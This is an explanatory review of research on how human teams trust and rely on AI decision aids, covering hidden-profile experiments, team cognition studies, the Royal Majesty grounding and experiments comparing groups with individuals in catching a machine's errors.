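Zercher and colleagues gave this task to 215 students in 81 teams. The students had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to half an hour to discuss them, and each earned a €3 bonus if the team chose correctly. Some teams also had a chatbot called Alex, built on GPT-3.5. In one version, Alex had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the other, Alex took the place of the third member and had only that person's 24 facts, so it recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers did not tell the teams how many of the facts Alex had.

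| Team | Chose Gamma | Facts known to all that came up | Facts known to one that came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 7 of 25 (28%) | 58% | 39% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 19 of 28 (68%) | 82% | 79% |
| Two people and an AI with some of the facts | 8 of 28 (29%) | 86% | 58% |

Teams without an AI did about as well as if they had chosen at random. They mentioned only 39 percent of the facts that a single member knew, even though the researchers had told them that each member held some unique information. An AI with all the facts more than doubled the success rate. An AI with only some of them led to much more discussion but no better decisions.

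Zercher and colleagues attribute the last result to mistrust. People could not confirm facts that only Alex had, so they questioned Alex more often and returned to their initial preferences. All eight teams that chose correctly with this version had at least one member who had preferred Gamma from the start. Average trust in Alex was 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for the version with all the facts.

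But these teams were right to be suspicious, since the recommendation was wrong. Of the 22 teams whose discussions the researchers could analyse, nine followed it anyway. The students rated their trust after the discussion, so low trust may have been a result of the bad recommendation as well as a reason for rejecting it. The teams needed to reject Alex's conclusion and keep its facts, but few managed this. Although 22 teams got Alex to list everything it had, only five of them chose Gamma.

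A more accurate understanding of the machine might have helped. If the teams had known that Alex had an incomplete file like everyone else's, they could have weighed its input alongside other members' instead of deferring to it. The experiment did not test this, but researchers could by telling only some teams what information Alex has.

The success of the better-informed AI is weaker evidence of good teamwork than it looks, because a team could choose correctly just by following its advice. Real organisations can rarely build such an AI, since much of what their staff know is not written down. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and might ask members what else they know, but even a better model cannot use facts that nobody gives it. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the AI with partial knowledge, because its teams had two people instead of three.

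### Shared understanding and performance

Teams with better shared understanding tend to perform better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of 3,738 groups to examine what they call team cognition, which covers both shared mental models and memory of who knows what. Its correlation with performance was 0.38 after correction for measurement error. Squaring that figure suggests that team cognition accounts for about 14 percent of the differences in performance between teams. Some of that overlaps with other advantages, such as team spirit and good coordination, but team cognition still explained a further 6.8 percent after these were taken into account.

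| What the studies measured | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Shared mental models, overall | 0.32 |
| – similarity between members | 0.30 |
| – accuracy | 0.34 |
| Memory of who knows what | 0.44 |

Accuracy came out only slightly ahead of similarity, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures. The small difference makes sense because similarity is itself useful for coordination. Two people carrying a piano need to agree on which way to turn, even if another way would be shorter. Accuracy and similarity also tend to go together, since people who have all learned the correct model resemble one another. Similarity should help least when the team's main job is to judge whether a claim is true, as it is for a team with a decision aid.

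It is not settled whether shared mental models or memory of who knows what is more strongly linked to team performance. Memory of who knows what had the stronger link overall, but among teams whose main job was to make decisions, shared mental models did (0.40, against 0.30). *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), an update with newer studies, found that shared mental models had the stronger link across all teams.

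It is also unclear how much of the link is causal. Success could help a team develop a common understanding, for example by keeping its members together longer. The correlation was 0.44 when someone rated the team's performance and 0.31 when researchers used an objective measure, which suggests that teams that look well coordinated may get generous ratings. According to *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), the link is stronger in field settings and in non-experimental studies, where other explanations are harder to rule out.

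These results are a good reason to care whether a team agrees on its task and roles, but they are much weaker evidence that agreement about the machine's limits matters. The 2010 analysis covered research up to 2008, before present-day AI, and it did not separate knowledge of equipment from other knowledge of the task. Experiments that improve people's understanding of an AI and then measure how they rely on it test this more directly.

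### Whether a machine can share the understanding

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can share in a team's understanding or is only something that people understand. In the more ambitious view, the machine is a member of the team. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* requires people to have a model of the team that includes the AI, and the AI to have one that includes the people. The review also found that researchers used inconsistent terms and lacked effective ways to measure such models, which makes it hard to tell whether any team has them.

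Lu and Yan, in *Syncing Minds and Machines* (2026), set a different standard, which they call "hybrid cognitive alignment". They assume that people and AI represent the world differently, so the two need only compatible representations, not identical ones, to anticipate and adapt to each other. How they develop these depends on whether the AI works like a tool, an assistant, a rigid teammate or a full teammate. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *For Humans and AI to Work Well together* (2026), Yan describes the result as expectations that develop gradually about what the AI is for, how to use it and when human judgment should come first. Lu and Yan offer a theory of how such expectations form, but no data on whether they improve decisions.

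Those expectations could exist only in people's heads. If Ana and Ben both learn never to trust the agent about roadworks, they have a better shared understanding, although the agent has not changed. A two-way understanding, in which the AI also learns what the people know, is more demanding, and interviews suggest that it is rare. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. They had learned what the AI was good at, but it picked up their expertise only within a single conversation. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one said. They compared the relationship to that of a boss and an employee, and they checked the AI's facts in a way they would not check a supervisor's.

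Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI lacks a lasting directory of who knows what. This may already be out of date for some products, because several chatbots can now carry information from one conversation to the next. But a good colleague does more than remember that Ana works in finance. They would also notice that Ben is the right person to answer the question about the shop, and ask him. The interviews were about people working with an AI on their own, so they don't show what happens when an AI has to keep track of a whole team.

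Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) take a position between these views in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*. They think an AI could partly fill the role that shared models and memory play in human teams by keeping a common record of the evidence, the assumptions, the reasons for each decision and the AI's limitations. But developers would have to design it to do this, and users often form wrong ideas about how a system behaves.

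Whether the agent counts as a party to the understanding matters little for the decision about the shop. An agent that noted "this analysis does not include local conditions" would help even if it had no model of Ana or Ben. If they believed that it had checked the roadworks, it could still mislead them, even with a detailed model of both. They have to decide how far to rely on the agent, so they need an accurate picture of its limits, however well it models them.

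## The argument that trust without shared understanding harms team decisions

Ana and Ben could both trust the agent that recommends closing their shop while neither knows that it ignores roadworks. On one view, this combination is the dangerous one: a team decides badly when its members trust a machine more than their common grasp of the problem, and of the machine, can support. Written out as an argument, the view has four premises:

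1. The more people trust a machine, the more they rely on it.
2. To spot a wrong recommendation, someone must know about the problem and about the machine's limits.
3. In a team, different members hold different parts of that knowledge.
4. Members who trust the machine highly are less likely to voice what they know and combine it.

If these premises are true, teams with high trust and poor shared understanding should be the most likely to accept wrong recommendations. The fourth premise is the weakest, because little evidence supports it directly and some suggests the opposite.

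### Trust and reliance

Decades of research support the first premise, that trust affects people's decisions to rely on technology. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, counts this among the consistent findings since 2004. It also lists other influences on reliance, so reliance can change while trust stays the same.

This seems to have happened in an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. They studied six charts of the planned descent, made a first decision, saw the recommendation of a scripted "AI Mission Computer", and then made a final decision. Before the charts, some participants also saw the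 context of the landing: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry.

In one phase, with 90 people, the computer was right in 60 percent of landings and failed under particular weather conditions. The researchers did not tell participants which ones. When the computer was wrong, people with context were less likely to end up agreeing with it (*p* = 0.0006), and their agreement fell towards 40 percent. Yet context made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the computer's capabilities (*p* = 0.48).

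One questionnaire after ten landings may be too blunt to detect a small change, and the ratings did drift downwards with more context. The result can also be reconciled with the premise, since trust may set how much people rely on a machine in general, while knowledge determines when they rely on it. The first premise then holds as a tendency, but lowering a team's trust is not the only way to stop it from following bad advice.

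### What it takes to spot a wrong recommendation

The Mars experiment also supports the second premise, since the people who resisted the bad advice were those who could see the weather in which the computer failed. A follow-up, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), compared context with explanations using data from 180 people. Some of them saw a one-sentence reason for the computer's verdict, such as that the heating looked risky. People with neither context nor explanations made the right final decision in about 70 percent of landings, while people with either or both were right in about 80 percent. Always following the computer would have been right in 60 percent.

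Explanations and context worked about equally well by that measure, but people who saw only explanations deferred to the computer slightly more. People with context were better at recognizing the conditions in which it made mistakes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the data for two of the four groups came from the earlier experiments.

*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, calls the person and the computer a team and measures their shared awareness by how often the person's own verdict matches the computer's. In an earlier phase, where the computer was always right, context raised the match rate from 60–85 percent to 80–95 percent. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with a computer that is never wrong is the same as performing well, yet it still describes participants without context as over-relying on the computer.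 When the computer is wrong in four landings out of ten, a person who always matched it would share all its mistakes.

All these participants worked alone. Each had the dust storms on their own screen and did not depend on a colleague to mention them.

The second premise is also too strong, because either kind of knowledge can be enough on its own. Ben can reject the agent's recommendation because he knows about the roadworks, even if he doesn't know what data the agent used. Ana can reject it without knowing what disrupted this month, because she knows that the agent handles disrupted months badly. Sometimes neither kind is needed, such as when a clerk with a second set of sales figures notices that the totals differ.

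The National Academies quote Chiou and Lee as saying that calibrating trust makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. The premise therefore holds only if somebody knows something the machine doesn't, or has a source of information that doesn't depend on the machine.

### Knowledge in separate heads

In the hidden-profile experiments, researchers deliberately divide the facts among team members. Knowledge is often divided in ordinary teams too, because members are hired for different jobs. For example, the person who set up the agent may know the most about its limits but never have seen the shop, while the person who runs the shop may never have used the agent.

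The third premise is true of teams whose members have different jobs or different sources, and the argument applies mainly to them. Two radiologists reading the same image have nearly the same evidence, so they have little to pool. In other teams, one expert knows everything that matters and the rest only have to listen. There may also be teams in which nobody knows the relevant fact. In the invented ratings from the shop example, both Ana and Ben thought that roadworks had almost nothing to do with the agent's errors, so discussing the errors with each other would not have supplied the missing fact.

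### Whether trust keeps people quiet

The first three premises could be true of a team whose members all talk freely and discover the machine's errors. The argument therefore holds only if trust changes what members say to one another.

Some evidence suggests that machines have this effect. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* reports that people in teams with an AI fall back on minimal, task-focused exchanges, without the rich discussion of information found in effective human teams. But the article attributes this to the AI's presence, which could reduce discussion because members trust the AI, don't know how to talk to it, or spend their time answering its messages.

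Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulated clinical environment. In the higher-performing teams, members who drew more information from the AI also proposed more new hypotheses and spoke up more, while drawing information from human colleagues was associated with less of both. This counts against the idea that relying on a machine generally makes people less willing to speak up.

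The study makes it hard to defend a general rule that trust makes people stay silent, but it doesn't refute the premise. Consulting an AI is different from trusting it, and a doctor may question an AI closely because they doubt its answer. The study was also observational, so good teams may do more of everything, and the link did not appear in the weaker teams.

The pilot-hiring experiment by Zercher and colleagues doesn't support the premise either. Even in the teams that had no AI to trust, most of the facts that only one member knew never came up. People keep information to themselves for many other reasons, such as rank, haste and fear of looking foolish.

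An experiment would settle the matter if it raised trust in randomly chosen teams and then counted what their members said. Until someone runs one, it is easier to accept the more modest premise that people who trust a machine give less weight to contrary information, including what a colleague tells them. If so, a team could miss errors even when its members talk a lot.

### Four combinations of trust and understanding

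Ana and Ben can trust the agent a lot or a little, and their shared understanding of the shop, their roles and the agent's limits can be good or poor. Each of these four combinations puts them at risk of a different failure.

The argument warns about the combination of high trust and poor understanding. In that case, they close the shop because neither of them brings up the roadworks. They will also miss problems that the agent never raises.

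A team that has high trust in an agent and understands it well seems ideal. Its members accept the agent's work on ordinary shops and take over when there are roadworks. They are still exposed to a failure nobody has seen before, or to an update that makes their knowledge outdated. Because they have been right about the agent so often, they may be slow to notice either problem.

If trust is low but understanding is good, the team will catch the error about the roadworks. But it will also waste effort rechecking figures that the agent almost never gets wrong, and will sometimes overrule the agent when it is right.

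Low trust and poor understanding together make teams' decisions erratic. Members can't tell good advice from bad, so they discount all of it and either stick with what they already thought or defer to whoever is senior. Some of the teams with the partly informed AI in Zercher's experiment seem to have behaved this way.

That high trust and poor understanding should produce the most accepted errors can mean two things. Here are some invented chances that a wrong recommendation gets through:

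| Team | If the two effects simply add up | If understanding protects against trust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust, poor understanding | 70% | 70% |
| Low trust, poor understanding | 40% | 40% |
| High trust, good understanding | 40% | 15% |
| Low trust, good understanding | 10% | 10% |

In both versions, the team with high trust and poor understanding does worst. In the first, high trust lowers performance by 30 percentage points however well the team understands the machine, so even a well-informed team should try to trust it less. In the second, high trust lowers performance by 30 points when understanding is poor but only 5 when it is good, so a well-informed team can trust the machine with little risk. People who say that trust is harmful *without* shared understanding presumably mean the second version, but the four premises establish only that trust and understanding both matter.

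Trust may even do the least harm in teams that know the least, because their members have no knowledge contradicting the machine that trust could lead them to hold back. The argument works best for a team whose members have the necessary information between them but don't realise that it bears on the machine's answer.

### The nearest experiments

To choose between the two versions, researchers would have to vary trust and shared understanding separately in teams of several people. No published experiment seems to have done this.

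The closest design again has one person and one machine. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, a dissertation from the same university, Walsh (2023) had 117 people decide where on a map to place a resource before a natural disaster. A decision aid marked a block of nine squares that was supposed to contain the best one. Choosing a purple square lost 25 points because everyone had left those areas, but Walsh told some participants that the areas were densely populated and worth 50 points. Walsh also told some of these misinformed participants that the aid had the same information as they did and was 100 percent accurate, and told the rest of them that the aid was not always accurate and assigned purple squares a different value.

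People with only the wrong value scored about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who had correct information about both the squares and the aid. Those who also had the false description of the aid scored about 22 points lower than the correctly informed group. Both estimates have a standard error of about 5 points, so the 9-point difference between them is imprecise.

Walsh had no group that knew the right value of the squares but believed the aid was perfect. Such a group would have lost about 9 points if the two effects are additive, and less if understanding protects against the harm from trust.

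Over-trust also seems an unlikely cause of the extra loss. The aid had the correct value for purple squares, so following it should have steered people away from them. More likely, people who thought the aid shared their information had no reason to suspect that their information was wrong. Those who knew that the aid valued the squares differently had a clue to the error, and over the 12 rounds they closed much of the gap with the correctly informed group. This supports the idea that people need an accurate understanding of the machine, but it is weak evidence about trust.

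In *Let's Think Together!*, Beau Schelble and colleagues studied teams of three that allocated scarce resources in a simulated emergency response. Some teams were all human, and others had one or two AI members. The mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt they had less shared understanding. The actual similarity of their mental models varied inconsistently. Explicitly shared goals and communication about actions were particularly useful to the mixed teams.

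The researchers varied who was in the team and measured trust and understanding as outcomes, so the study can't show how either one affects the number of errors a team accepts. A team with two AI members also has only one person, so a failure to communicate between people can't occur there.

Researchers could test this argument directly by giving every team the same machine adviser and randomly assigning two briefings. One would describe the adviser's successes, to raise trust, and the other would explain where it fails. The researchers would plant wrong recommendations and record who knew of contrary evidence, who mentioned it and what the team did next. People who learn where a machine fails may also trust it less, so the researchers would have to measure both trust and understanding to check that each briefing changed only the one it was meant to change.

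### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Without such an experiment, a well-documented accident can at least show whether the steps of the argument occur together in a real team. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the voyage.

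About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's satellite receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known one, its speed and its heading. The estimate took no account of wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The map on the console looked no different, and for some 33 hours it showed the ship on its planned track. (Lee and See's shorter account gives 24 hours.)

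The officers had several checks, but most of them depended on the same source. The master, who commanded the ship, required the officers to plot its position by hand on a chart every hour. They took the figures from the satellite receiver, so their plots always agreed with the map. An alarm was designed to sound if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. But both were now estimates from the same speed and compass readings, so they matched and no alarm sounded. A second system, Loran-C, used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the grounding site. One officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them.

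By the last evening, several people held evidence that something was wrong:

| Time | What someone knew | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | The chief officer had passed a buoy on radar but could not see it in the glare of the sunset. | He told neither the master nor the next officer that he had not confirmed it by eye. |
| From 20:30 | The lookouts saw a yellow light and then several high red lights. | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Nobody told the master, who came to the bridge soon afterwards. |
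| 21:45 | The second officer had not seen the next buoy. | He told the master that he had. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout saw blue and white water straight ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. |

The buoy the chief officer passed was probably a different one, marking a hazard many miles west of the shipping lane. The red lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the lane. Together, these observations would have been hard to reconcile with the map.

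The case supports the first three premises well. The second officer said he had reported a buoy he had not seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB described the officers as, in effect, "sailing the map display". To recognise the error, someone had to know what should be visible from a ship in the lane, or what the alarm could detect, and the relevant observations were divided among at least four people.

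The officers shared an inaccurate understanding of the system. They all testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, yet none of them noticed the letters on that voyage. The NTSB concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line that nobody, except possibly the navigator, was fully proficient with the system. The master, who understood it no better than his officers, repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge to ask about the buoys and compared the answers with a map that depended on the same faulty receiver.

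The evidence on silence is mixed. The chief officer fits the fourth premise, because he later explained that the displays had made confirming the buoy seem unnecessary, so he would have seen no reason to mention the glare. The lookouts do not fit it, because they spoke up each time, but their reports went no further than the second officer. Trust in the map could explain why he dismissed them, consistent with the more modest premise, but it explains less well why he misinformed the master. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and may have been reluctant to admit that he had missed a buoy, although the investigators do not give that as a reason.

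One accident cannot show how often this happens. The crew had normally steered by the satellite receiver for the ship's three years or so in service, and trust was probably as high and understanding as poor on many voyages that ended safely. The NTSB also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The depth alarm didn't help either, because somebody had left it at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of three metres, it would have gone off several times before the grounding.

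### Whether trust and understanding grow together

The argument would matter little if trusting teams were nearly always well-informed, and some evidence suggests they are. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study by Hanna and Richards in which people worked with animated software characters, and those who reported better shared mental models also trusted their artificial teammates more. In Schelble's emergency-response teams, low trust in the AI was also associated with a weaker sense of common understanding.

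Both findings rely on people's own ratings of how well they understood one another or the machine, and those ratings can be wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would probably have rated their own understanding highly. When researchers instead improved people's knowledge of the Mars landings, trust did not increase.

Experience can also build trust faster than it builds understanding. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) list findings that investigators draw on, including that operators come to see reliable systems as trustworthy. Each uneventful voyage gives a crew another reason to trust the receiver without teaching them how it fails.

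A crew can draw the wrong lesson even from failures it sees. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver sometimes lost its signal for a few minutes, which the officers called "chopping". When this happened, the map jumped about and a loud alarm usually sounded, so they could reasonably conclude that bad satellite data would be obvious. On the last voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent, so their experience made them more confident in a false position.

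### Whether a reliable machine makes understanding unnecessary

A team with a nearly perfect machine might do better to follow it and spend its time on something else. This is often true for an office that receives thousands of low-stakes, reversible recommendations. The National Academies quote Chiou and Lee's point that people may sensibly rely even on an AI that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important.

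The objection is weaker when a failure is rare but very expensive. Suppose an officer spends one minute every hour comparing the two positioning systems, and an officer's time costs $50 an hour. Over three years of continuous sailing, the comparisons would take 438 hours and cost about $22,000. With $7 million at stake, they would be worth making even for a 1 in 300 chance of preventing one such grounding in that time.

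The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot itself had compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they differed. The objection is therefore right that good design can spare a crew from having to understand everything.

But somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together, and the manufacturers of this ship's equipment did not, even though each device worked as its designers intended. The company that made the receiver programmed it to mark its data as invalid whenever it lost the satellites, and assumed that other equipment would read the mark. The company that made the autopilot did not program it to read the mark, because its designers expected a satellite receiver to send only satellite positions.

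Diligence also cannot make up for a crew's lack of understanding. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master had ordered. The positions came from the receiver, so the plots could never reveal a fault in it, but an officer would have had to think about the source of the numbers to realize this.

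## Whether groups catch a machine's errors better than individuals

A second person helps most when the two people's errors are independent. On the *Royal Majesty*, a second officer repeating the hourly plot would have made the same mistake as the first, because both would have copied the position from the same receiver. If two radiologists each miss 20 percent of tumours and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 percent, but if they both miss the same faint tumours, the pair will still miss 20 percent.

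*Correlated errors* are mistakes that several people make on the same cases because they relied on the same source. When a whole team reads a decision aid's advice, the members who follow it will all be wrong where it is wrong, even if their training and experience differ.

### Three people and one machine

Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions and decide by majority vote. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three will be right on 34.3 percent of the questions and exactly two on 44.1 percent, so the group will be right 78.4 percent of the time:

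0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

They then get advice from a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, like the one in the earlier example with a single person. Its errors are independent of theirs. Each member follows it on half the questions, chosen at random and independently of the others, and answers the rest unaided. When the machine is right, each member is right 85 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7). When it is wrong, each is right only 35 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.7). The same voting formula then gives the group's accuracy:

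| How often each member follows the machine | Group right overall | Group right when the machine is right | Group right when the machine is wrong | One member right when the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 70% |
| Half the time | 80.8% | 93.9% | 28.2% | 35% |
| Always | 80.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes from row to row. When members begin to follow the machine half the time, accuracy rises by about two points, but the share of the machine's errors that the group catches falls from 78 percent to 28 percent. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook this drop.

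At that level of deference, the group also catches fewer of the machine's errors than a single member does (28 percent against 35). A majority vote is more accurate than the individual members when each is usually right, and less accurate when each is usually wrong. With these numbers, the group catches fewer of the machine's errors than a single member once members follow the machine on more than 29 percent of questions.

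The group could use the machine better. If all three people answer before they see its advice, the group can count that advice as a fourth vote and use it to break ties. The group then overrules the machine only when all three people disagree with it. Under this rule, the group is right 84.7 percent of the time, the best any rule can do with these four answers, and catches 34 percent of the machine's errors. This works only because the three people's answers are independent.

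The example assumes that the members are equally able, never talk, and cannot tell good advice from bad. Real people's errors overlap even without a machine, so 78.4 percent is optimistic for an unaided group. People who can spot some of the bad advice would do better than the table shows. Discussion could help or hurt, depending on whether the member who notices the error persuades the others or gives in.

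### Two-person crews

When two people watch instruments, either can report a problem without a vote, so the pair misses an event only if both people miss it. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students with an automated monitor missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag. If two such students watched together and their misses were independent, the pair would miss 17 percent.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not flag (omission errors) and to follow the automation when other instruments contradicted it (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

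Skitka's report to NASA evidently describes the same experiment, with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. They flew four simulated flights with the same kind of monitor, which again failed 12 times. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments and also worked on 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

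The study therefore compared one person alone with one person and a distracted colleague. That is realistic for a cockpit, but an undistracted partner might have caught more. With 48 crews on each side, the study could also have missed a small benefit, though it would probably have detected a drop from 41 to 17 percent.

Before the experiment, there were reasons to expect either result. People often work harder at a familiar task when someone else is present, but they tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites a 1989 study in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The crew experiment cannot separate this loafing from reliance on the monitor, because every crew had the monitor. Testing pairs without it would have shown whether students relied too much on the machine or on each other.

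Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also studied two-person crews in a parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, and published a study of aircrews in 2001. The crews still made both kinds of error, so a second pilot does not eliminate them. Because no pilots flew alone in the simulation, it could not show whether a second pilot reduces these errors.

### Groups that followed the machine more

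A crew can miss a machine's error because nobody checks for it. Discussion groups may follow a machine's mistakes more often than individuals do, even though every member has the case in front of them. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, software that several US states have used for this purpose. Some workers decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

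Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned the true outcomes, so they saw the software make mistakes. They then judged six more defendants and earned 40 cents for each correct decision.

| | 93 individuals | 92 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
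| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the software more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They lost nearly as much from bad advice as they gained from good advice, so the difference in correct decisions was not statistically significant. The software was right on 56.7 percent of the defendants in the pool. If it had been right on 80 percent and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have made about 67 percent of decisions correctly and individuals about 60 percent.

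Voting alone probably doesn't explain why groups followed more wrong advice. If individuals follow wrong advice 53 percent of the time, a majority of three would follow it about 55 percent of the time, well below the groups' 68 percent. The comparison is rough, because 43 of the groups had two members and some defendants were harder to judge than others. But it suggests that something in the discussions increased deference to the advice.

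The chat logs contain some likely causes. The first message in every chatroom came from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated the software's prediction, and many groups began by discussing it. Some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle arguments: "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Letting the machine break ties was a good rule in the example with three voters, but that machine was better than any member and the members had answered independently. In the chatrooms, the software was about as accurate as the people it advised, and they had seen its prediction before they said anything.

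Groups had some advantages. When they correctly overruled the software, they were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were right about 48.4 percent of Black defendants, 14 points lower than their rate for White defendants. The gap for groups was 1.8 points. But talking did not noticeably improve group members' understanding of the software. When asked which facts most influenced its predictions, both they and individuals gave answers almost unrelated to the truth.

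The 68 percent figure counts some groups as over-relying that would have made the same mistake without the software, because Chiang and colleagues did not record what people thought about these defendants before they saw the prediction. Assignment to the two conditions was also not fully random, since 22 of the 93 individuals had been assigned to a group but could not form one.

### Groups that followed it less

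Groups did better than individuals in an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had master's students solve 19 puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. Its scripted answers were correct for 13 puzzles and wrong for six, and the first nine were all correct to build trust. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest worked in groups of four. The paper's text gives six groups, but its statistics imply seven.

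Everyone first spent a minute answering alone. Some groups then discussed the puzzle for a minute, saw the chatbot's answer, and had another minute to decide. Other groups saw the chatbot's answer straight away and had two minutes to discuss it.

Students working alone with the chatbot got 69.1 percent of answers right, almost the same as the chatbot's 68.4 percent. Groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's advice reached 75 percent, and groups that saw the advice before talking reached 79 percent. Groups were also less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Groups that talked first were the least likely to do this, but they also kept more of their wrong answers when the chatbot was right.

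Natali and colleagues conclude that deliberation with peers improves performance most, but in the groups that talked first, errors fell more after the chatbot's advice arrived. A vote weighted by the members' confidence would have produced 38 errors in 76 answers. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the advice, with another minute of discussion, reduced them to about 19. The extra minute may have contributed to the larger improvement.

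The finding that groups abandoned fewer correct answers also calls for caution. Individuals started from a first guess made in a minute, while the groups that talked first started from an answer four people had already agreed on. People who have just defended an answer to one another may be harder to persuade, for good reasons or bad ones. With so few groups, one unusually strong or stubborn group could also have shifted the results. Neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the chatbot.

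Experts can resist bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. For one question, they had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One team correctly said nitrogen. One AI agreed, but the other made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93 percent confidence. The team kept its answer.

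Across 1,440 such decisions, Gor and colleagues put over-reliance, where teams dropped a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, at 1.7 percent. Under-reliance, where teams failed to replace a wrong answer with a correct suggestion, was 3.9 percent. Teams working with their AIs did better than either the people or the AIs alone. In 5.5 percent of cases, they found the right answer although neither the players nor the AIs had it at first.

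In another part of the game, an AI could answer before anyone had checked it, and the players had to judge when to mute it. A wrong answer lost the team points. One clue described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had already lost the team points.

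This tournament shows that some teams can resist bad advice, but not that teams resist it better than individuals, because no one played alone with the same AIs. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones. Their accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent, and players who watched them fail in public had good reason to stay alert.

### Why the results differ

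These studies differ in the work people did, how much they knew, and whether they had their own answer before the machine's advice arrived, which may explain why the studies seem to contradict each other.

| Study | People | Task | Answer before advice | Result for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | Watch instruments | None | Same error rates as individuals |
| Chiang and colleagues | Online workers | Predict reoffending | None on the test cases | Followed wrong advice more often than individuals |
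| Natali and colleagues | Master's students | Solve logic puzzles | Each member, and in some groups the group too | Abandoned correct answers less often than individuals |
| Gor and colleagues | Experienced quiz players | Answer quiz questions | The team | Rarely abandoned correct answers; no individuals to compare |

The results conflict partly because Chiang and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction, while Natali and colleagues counted only cases in which people started with the right answer and gave it up.

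The task probably matters too. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so one such student may be enough for the group to solve it. Members of a jury-like group can't prove whether a particular defendant will reoffend, so when they disagree, deferring to the software is a convenient way to settle the matter. If this explanation is right, groups should be good at catching a machine's errors when one member can prove the error to the others, and poor at it when the evidence is ambiguous.

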